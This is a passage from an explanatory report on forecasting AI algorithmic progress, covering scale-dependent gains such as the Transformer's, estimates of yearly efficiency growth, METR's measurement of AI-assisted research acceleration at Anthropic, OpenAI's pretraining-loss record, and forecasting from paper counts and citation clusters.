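which means it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Within the range of the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one. By extrapolation, it was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. An early-style Transformer without the later changes had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so those changes save roughly the same share of compute at any scale.

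The gain from a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text also depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from following the 2022 advice. The formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

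They then estimated how much more efficient training had become by 2023, taking 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as that year's compute. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives a factor of 352, correcting the balance of model size and data gives 3.7, and everything else they counted gives 2.6. The product is about 3,360. The 88% share of the two scale-dependent advances is measured on a log scale, as ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360).

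At 10^16 FLOP, the same methods together would have given only about a 20-fold gain. The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. The efficiency of the newest Transformers in the study grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to slightly simpler Transformers.

The factor of 3,360 is uncertain because the experiments were small. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the results over roughly five more orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two values of α is 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the factor ranges from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

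Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the importance of scale might change with scale. If so, the curves would bend beyond the range tested. It also notes that AI capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data explains that improvement more easily than the delayed benefits of old algorithms do.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be a third scale-dependent advance. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for these models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with larger estimates, 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

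Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort methods by whether their gains depend on compute. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as dependent, and layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as independent. Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. In their experiments, its gain was 0.52 (clearly harmful) in a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.96 (roughly neutral) in one of about 110 million. As with multi-query attention, the second value is probably too low, because the larger sparse model ended with a lower loss than the standard one.

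The gains from the supposedly independent methods also changed with scale. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together had a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger one. Since one model was only about twice the size of the other, and both trained for a twelfth of the usual number of steps, these tests can't separate a real trend from noise. The classification relies mostly on results from other papers, in which the dependent methods tend to have larger gains.

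### From a scaling curve to an adoption date

If a method's gain grows steadily with compute, a forecaster can estimate when it will become worth using. Suppose the new method breaks even with the old one at a compute of C₀, and that at any other compute C its gain is

g = (C ÷ C₀)^b

where b measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. The Transformer's b, compared with the LSTM, is the 0.28 calculated above. Suppose also that developers will switch when the gain reaches k, which has to be large enough to cover the cost and risk of changing a system that already works. They reach that point when

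C = C₀ × k^(1/b)

If their compute is now C₁ and grows r-fold each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(C₀ × k^(1/b) ÷ C₁) ÷ ln(r)

The table shows this calculation for an imaginary method that breaks even at 10^18 FLOP. In this example, developers use 10^20 FLOP today, their compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and they will switch to the method for a tenfold gain. All these inputs are illustrative.

| b | Gain today | Compute at which the gain reaches 10 | Wait |
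|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 3.6 | 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 years |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 10^28 FLOP | 13.1 years |

A small error in b can move the forecast date by years. The method's gain today would be 3.2 with b at 0.25 and 2.5 with b at 0.20, which look similar, but the forecast dates are 1.6 years apart. The gain developers would need before switching matters even more. If a threefold gain were enough and b were 0.25, they would already have reason to switch.

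A forecaster would have to estimate b from experiments at different scales, as

b = ln(g₂ ÷ g₁) ÷ ln(C₂ ÷ C₁)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gains at compute C₁ and C₂. The two sparse-attention results show what goes wrong if the scales are too close. They give a b of about 0.8, which would bring a tenfold gain at only about 19 times the compute of the larger run. That is hard to believe, because Sanderson and colleagues estimate from other papers that sparse attention's gain is between 4.8 and 7. The experiments need to cover several orders of magnitude, as those of Gundlach and colleagues came closer to doing.

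The formula fits the Transformer reasonably well. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM passed 10 at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original Transformer paper. The formula would therefore have predicted no wait, and language model developers did switch quickly. This is only a consistency check, because the curves come from experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran years later.

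The calculation also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute only doubled each year, the wait would be 6.6 years instead of 3.3, and in a freeze like the one Moravec described, it would never end. The calculation leaves out savings outside training, such as the faster text generation that led developers to adopt multi-query attention, and the chance that a better method arrives first.

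Some methods help less as compute grows, so growth in compute can determine when a method stops being useful rather than when it becomes useful. Careful filtering of training text may be an example. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that using all the text is best when there is enough compute.

### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

The table combines Barnett's research costs with the gains from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and formulas.

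| Method | Compute in the original paper | Gain in small runs | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, compared with LSTM | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 8 to 29 | About 350, by extrapolation |
| Rotary position encoding | 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 | Probably similar |
| SwiGLU | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 | Probably similar |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 10^23 FLOP | About 1 at 10^19 FLOP | 3.7, by formula |

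The amount of compute needed to find a method is a poor guide to its value. The Transformer was among the methods on Barnett's list that took the least compute to find, and it brought by far the largest gain. Finding it took little compute because its gain was already large in small experiments, even though most of its eventual benefit came later.

Finding Chinchilla's result was expensive because it could hardly show up in small experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that nobody corrected the 2020 advice sooner because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. The numbers support both reasons. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from the correction reached a factor of 2 at about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Their trend for notable models passed that point in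 2021, and the correction came in March 2022. The largest models had passed it earlier, so their developers wasted compute for longer.

The table also helps explain why the studies seem to disagree about limits on compute. Barnett, who counts methods, finds that strict limits would still have allowed about half of them. Gundlach and colleagues, who look at the size of the gains, warn that such limits could slow algorithmic progress substantially. For example, under a limit set at GPT-2's training compute, researchers could have found the Transformer but could not have trained a model large enough to get a 350-fold gain from it.

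Researchers still disagree about how well small experiments can reveal advances that depend on scale. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers have.

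Evidence from the Transformer supports Davidson's view. Gundlach and colleagues detected its steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight older graphics chips. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. A forecaster who sees a promising curve from small models should allow for a substantial chance that it will not continue at larger scale.

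More compute should also make scale-dependent advances easier to discover. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the Transformer by 2026. Even a clumsy version might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, instead of 1,000 for a good one, and its inventors would almost certainly notice. In 2017, a bad implementation might have hidden most of the benefit. If this is right, the hazard rate for such an advance rises each year that compute grows, even if the number of researchers stays the same. The argument is plausible but untested, and it applies only to methods that somebody tries.

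Algorithms also affect how much compute developers can use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. They still think the work on designs was important, because much of it kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

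ZeRO is one such method. It leaves the calculation unchanged, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 at every scale, but it lets developers train models that would not otherwise fit in their chips' memory. A forecaster who takes growth in compute as given is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding methods like this in time.

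## Extrapolating the rate of algorithmic progress

Forecasts of effective compute need two growth rates, one for compute and one for algorithmic efficiency. Developers can count their chips, but researchers have to infer the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years and estimating how much of the improvement did not come from more compute.

### How researchers estimate a yearly rate

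The simplest method fits a formula to the scores of many models:

S = a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × t

Here S is a model's score, C its training compute, t its year, and a, b and c are constants. If b is 10 and c is 5, multiplying compute by ten adds 10 points, and a year of progress adds 5 points at the same compute. A year of progress therefore raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

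The date term covers all improvement over the years that compute doesn't explain. Researchers attribute this improvement to algorithms, but some of it may come from other changes, such as cleaner training text or developers' familiarity with the tests.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a more detailed formula:

L = E + A ÷ (N × e^(pt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(qt))^β

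L is the loss, E the loss that even a perfect model would have, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since the start of the data. The other letters are fitted constants. In the formula, each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging both the model and its training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute-equivalent gain from a year of progress is e^(p+q).

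They fitted this formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months), a gain of about threefold a year (1.8 to 5.3). They estimated the total gain over the period at 22,000-fold, an average of 2.5-fold a year over eleven years, which is within the range above.

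The range is wide partly because compute has increased over time. If every new model uses more compute than the last, we can't tell from the data whether scores rose because of the added compute or because of other progress over time. The table is based on hypothetical leading models whose compute grows fourfold and whose scores rise 11 points each year. All three rows fit these data equally well.

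| Points from ten times the compute | Points credited to each year | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.1-fold |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2-fold |
| 8 | 6.2 | 6.0-fold |

A 20% error in the estimated effect of compute is enough to turn an estimated threefold gain from algorithms into a sixfold one. Small recent models help separate the two effects, because they use newer algorithms without being large.

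A newer estimate uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model of ability M should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(M − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The leading models gained about 0.6 units a year on this scale, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing those gains with training compute gives an algorithmic gain of about sixfold a year.

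The threefold and sixfold estimates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress sped up. Benchmark scores include gains from training done after pretraining, while a base model's loss does not. Scores can also rise because developers train models for the kinds of questions in the benchmarks.

Both methods also require knowing how much compute each model used, which companies often keep secret. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used for the company's Claude models have usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and he credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of three, they underestimate its algorithmic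 efficiency by the same factor. Spread over three years, that error would hide an efficiency gain of a factor of 1.4 per year.

Part of the date term may also come from using old ideas, such as the Transformer, in larger models.

### From a rate to a date

If compute grows by a factor G_C each year and algorithmic efficiency by G_A, effective compute rises by a factor R in

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(G_C × G_A)

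years. The table gives the wait for a 1,000-fold rise.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 2.8 |
| None | 3-fold | 6.3 |

The two published estimates give dates only about seven months apart if compute keeps growing fourfold. The gap is larger if growth in compute slows, because algorithms then account for most of the growth.

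These dates apply to the total, not to any one method.

### Why totals are smoother than single advances

Yearly progress combines many separate gains, so it varies proportionally less than they do. Suppose that advances arrive at random, six a year on average, and each improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2. The typical yearly gain is threefold, and most years fall between 1.9 and 4.7. Averaged over ten years, the yearly gain will usually lie between 2.6 and 3.4, even though nobody could have predicted the date of any one advance.

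Suppose the same long-run rate comes from tenfold advances that arrive about once every two years. No advance would arrive in 62% of years, and even a ten-year average would typically range from 1.8x to 5.0x per year. A trend is therefore easier to extrapolate if it comes from many small advances than from a few large ones.

The statistical method can also make progress look smoother than it was. Ho and colleagues fit a single rate to the whole period, so their formula gives a steady trend even if the gains came in bursts.

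Progress in older fields of computing was very uneven. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Each family consists of the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems with a million items, 30% of the families improved at least as fast as computer hardware, and this share rose to 43% for problems with a billion items.

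Many of these improvements were sudden. If researchers replace a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n × log₂(n), a problem with a million items needs about 50,000 times fewer steps, and one with a thousand items needs about 100 times fewer. An average across all 113 families would therefore be a poor forecast for any one family, because the most likely outcome is almost no change, but a huge jump is possible. Sherry and Thompson counted worst-case steps for problems with exact answers, so their percentages don't carry over to training language models.

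A closer comparison is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Because the hardware never changes, faster training has to come from better methods and software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. The average improvement cut the time by about 4%.

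Although the contest's progress came in many small steps, its public log of records shows that the pace was uneven. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024. Then, in under seven weeks, the time fell from 24.9 minutes to about five. It was down to roughly three minutes by January 2025, and the remaining improvement of a little more than a factor of two took over a year.

Deep new ideas came less often than new records. 4o4-ai's summary of an April 2026 METR note lists the training method Muon, at record 3, as a breakthrough. Another deep idea, a new form of attention, appears only at record 58. The log omits failed attempts, and some of the gains may not carry over to large models. But the uneven pace is hard to explain without considering how many people were working on the contest at the time.

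### Research effort as the driver

A trend line treats the calendar as the cause of progress. Economists instead model new ideas as the product of research, which needs people and, in AI, compute for experiments. A common form of the equation is

growth rate of A = k × (L^a × K^(1−a))^λ ÷ A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of research labour and K the compute for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles progress, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further gain is harder to find than the last.

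When labour and compute grow steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth as well. Its yearly factor is

G_A = (G_L^a × G_K^(1−a))^(λ/β)

In an illustrative case, a is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If labour grows 1.5-fold a year and experiment compute grows fourfold, algorithms improve 2.9-fold a year, close to the historical estimate of threefold. If growth in experiment compute drops to twofold a year, the algorithmic gain eventually falls to 1.9-fold. If growth in training compute also slows to twofold, effective compute takes about 5.1 years to rise 1,000-fold at the new rates. The trend-line calculation, which keeps the algorithmic gain at threefold, gives 3.9 years.

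The speedrun supports the idea that a given amount of progress takes a certain amount of effort. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. According to The Decoder, both approaches gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, although METR considers the figure very uncertain. At that rate, the full 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

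*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to a possible slowdown in compute growth. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute spending, and derives that time horizons must then grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the paper finds that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple trend line suggests.

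That delay follows from the assumption that algorithmic progress can't speed up while growth in compute slows. AI systems that do research could make that assumption false, because they add labour without adding human researchers. In the example above, ten times the labour would make algorithms improve twice as fast at first (10^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.0). The effect would then fade as ideas got harder to find, unless labour kept growing.

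Better algorithms could supply that growth by reducing the compute needed to run each AI researcher. If AI labour rises in proportion to A and compute for experiments stays fixed, progress accelerates on its own only if a × λ is greater than β. In the example, a × λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, so it doesn't. But nobody has measured these exponents well, and AI labour may grow faster than A because newer models are also more capable.

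METR tested AI labour on the speedrun by starting six AI models from record 78, set in March 2026, and letting each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At roughly $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for the same money. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built much stronger models, and evidence from inside both companies suggests that AI now contributes far more.

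### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the first long record of pretraining loss from a leading company. It reports the loss on OpenAI's own code and calls it log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

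*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A linear trend would have predicted a loss of 0.76 about three years too late. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.91. If loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from there, it would have reached 0.76 after 6.8 years, around the start of 2030. OpenAI had a model with that loss by November 2026. The error looks even worse under a scaling law, because steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall by less each year, not more.

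The data aren't enough to determine how much algorithmic progress caused the drop, because the answer depends heavily on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which OpenAI doesn't know. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, going from 0.91 to 0.76 requires six times the effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0, and 95 times if it is 0.5.

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that outsiders can explain most of the jump without assuming that AI contributed at all. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute took effect together. If so, the underlying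 rate of discovery may hardly have changed, and loss will fall more slowly once the backlog runs out.

The measurements may also be flawed. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. However, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same tokens and got 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the low values come from some quirk of OpenAI's models.

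Even accurate loss figures leave out much of what algorithms do. By thezvi's reading of the graph, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Capability made large gains throughout this period, but a forecaster who followed only loss would have seen stagnation before 2026 and then a sudden burst of progress.

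### Capability growth at Anthropic

METR also studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving by examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The models' scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

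METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, so the likely causes are better algorithms, data and reinforcement learning. METR's conclusion is also evidence against Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumption that capability grows in proportion to compute, although Anthropic may have spent much more compute on experiments than before.

How much of the speed-up came from AI is largely a matter of judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess as perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

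Staff reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In the research equation, with the exponents used earlier, 12 times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.1, because experiments still need compute. Those exponents were only illustrative, though, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, used measured output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, which he argues implies that individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

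METR's figure of 1.9 depends on several choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

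A ten-point gain at the top of the index may not represent the same amount of progress as one lower down, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index converts test results into points.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic had reported something similar in the spring, when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and the smaller Opus 4.7 only 1.0 above it. A forecaster who mistakes part of a jump for a change of slope will expect too much in later years.

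Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models and says Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's doubling. Anthropic's could therefore have come from starting to use large-scale reinforcement learning, with AI assistance playing a smaller role than METR thinks.

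Epoch AI's other data fit this explanation. In April 2026, it tested four measures of progress and found that three had sped up at about the time developers adopted reasoning and more reinforcement learning. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's capability scores show a smaller change than its loss. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's research, says that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure for the field since late 2024, 14 points a year, and OpenAI's models score higher on its own version of the index. OpenAI's researchers also said that the main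 ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from humans.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

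### How earlier forecasts of the speed-up did

Most forecasters who expected AI to speed up its own development expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Greenblatt's forecast looks closer to METR's estimate if it was only about the effect of AI, because dividing METR's 1.9 by the 1.2 it attributes to other causes leaves about 1.6. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3, and the estimate for all developers is 1.4. The forecast was probably too low, but the measurements are too uncertain to say by how much.

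Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. So even with full access to its own data, Anthropic could not say with confidence whether it had passed a threshold it had set itself.

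Other forecasts overestimated progress. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that both this scenario and extrapolations of METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. In the internal OpenAI data he relies on, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

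Both judgements can be right, because benchmark scores and the work of a research team are different targets, and AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks before it can manage long ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks the company's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

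### Extending a trend that has bent

A forecaster at the end of 2026 has to decide which rate of algorithmic progress to extrapolate. If progress doubles in speed, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, not sixfold, because the gains compound. With compute still growing fourfold a year, effective compute would then rise 1,000-fold in 1.9 years instead of 2.8.

The right rate to extrapolate depends on why progress sped up. If the cause was a backlog of delayed research, the boost would be temporary and the old rate would return. If it was the adoption of reinforcement learning, the faster rate would last as long as that method keeps producing gains. If it was AI labour, the rate could keep rising. METR, as quoted by thezvi, found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several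 times during the study.

The forecasts diverge most for pretraining loss. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five to six months at the rate since February 2026, or in 2.7 to 3.6 years at the older rate. The record has only 13 models, so a few new measurements could considerably change the estimate of the faster rate.

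## Forecasting from publication counts and networks of concepts

Unlike trends in efficiency or pretraining loss, research papers might show which methods will come next, because they reveal what people are working on and which ideas they have begun to combine. The simplest way to forecast from papers is to count those on a topic. More complicated approaches involve finding fast-growing groups of papers, or predicting which pairs of concepts will soon appear together for the first time.

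### Counting papers

The number of papers rises for almost every topic in AI. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of AI papers posted each month was doubling about every 23 months. At that rate it nearly triples in three years, so a topic whose count only doubled would lose about a third of its share of the field. Forecasters therefore usually track a topic's share of all papers.

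Small topics are harder to judge. A topic that goes from five papers a year to seven in three years has grown by 12% a year, but one research group could have written both extra papers. New methods start as small topics, so counts are least reliable early on, when a forecast would be most useful. Counting also requires a name to search for, so nobody could have counted papers on multi-query attention before Shazeer's 2019 paper.

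From 2011 to 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, teams at Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International led the work. They developed software to search papers and patents in English and Chinese for technical terms that were about to become important, and to show analysts the evidence for each choice. The software was meant to forecast two to five years ahead.

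FUSE's main difficulty was deciding what counted as success, as *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) explains. The programme's first manager co-wrote the paper. FUSE's researchers compared the software's rankings with experts' opinions, and later with how often people went on to use each term. Small changes in the counts of rare terms heavily distorted the growth rates, and the results depended on where the researchers set the threshold between emerging and ordinary terms. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the training data.

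After talking to potential users, the programme settled on a rough minimum for a useful list. At least 33% of the terms on it should become prominent (its precision), and it should contain at least 50% of all the terms that do (its recall). If 100 terms become prominent, a list of 150 that includes 50 of them just passes. Weather forecasters combine the two requirements in one number, the critical success index:

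hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

Here it is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Three-day forecasts of extreme weather commonly score slightly lower. FUSE led to some advances in research, but three years after it ended, Klavans and colleagues wrote that the field still had no accepted method for forecasting growth across many research areas.

### Fast-growing clusters of papers

Klavans and colleagues then tested a method of their own against the FUSE standard. Instead of following terms, they used citations to sort about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 clusters, each meant to represent a community working on one problem. They predicted which clusters would have "exceptional growth", meaning that their share of all papers would grow by more than 8% a year. The yearly growth factor is

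G = (S_target ÷ S_peak)^(1/n)

where S_target is the cluster's share three years after the forecast, S_peak its highest share up to the forecast, and n the number of years between the two. Measuring from the peak keeps a mere recovery from counting as growth. One cluster's share rose 14.8% a year for three years after a dip, but only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak, so it did not qualify.

The forecast combined four signs of growth: how recently a cluster had peaked, how new its papers were, whether they had begun to cite newer work than before, and how many had appeared in leading journals. The date of the peak alone is informative. In 2013, 27,302 clusters had at least 20 papers, and 1,177 of these (4.3%) went on to grow exceptionally. A forecaster who picked all 5,397 clusters that were at their peak that year would have identified 967 of the 1,177, for a recall of 82%, a precision of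 18% and a critical success index of 17%.

The full method did better. For clusters with at least 20 papers, it beat the 25% standard in most years, and it did so in six of nine broad fields of science and ten of eleven computing disciplines. When the test included smaller clusters, it fell short of the standard every year.

The test was easier than a real forecast in two ways. The method always picked 1.5 times as many clusters as later grew exceptionally, a number no forecaster would know in advance. In most years, citations from after the forecast date also affected which papers were clustered together. Only 2013 and 2014 were free of this problem, but Klavans and colleagues had used those years to set the weights of the four signs. With four weights and more than 160,000 cases, the method is very unlikely to have overfitted, but the weights might not suit later years.

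In practice, a similar model did much worse. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Murdick worked, built the model into its Map of Science, a public guide to research clusters from its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged grew as predicted, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In the data for a replacement model, just under 9% of all clusters grew that fast. If the share was similar while the old model was in use, picking clusters at random would have worked almost as well. If it was closer to 4.3%, as in 2013, the model was about twice as good as chance.

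The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 facts about each cluster, such as its age and how many countries contribute to it. ETO found that it predicted far better than the old type of model. However, the test clusters came from the same years as the training clusters, so the result doesn't show how well the network predicts in a new period. Its forecasts for 2026 to 2028 use data up to the end of 2025, and nobody can score them fully before 2029.

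The map can also introduce hindsight into a backtest. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the clusters are present-day groupings and don't record how fields split or merged in the past. A backtest that starts in 2015 therefore uses boundaries between fields that forecasters could not have known then.

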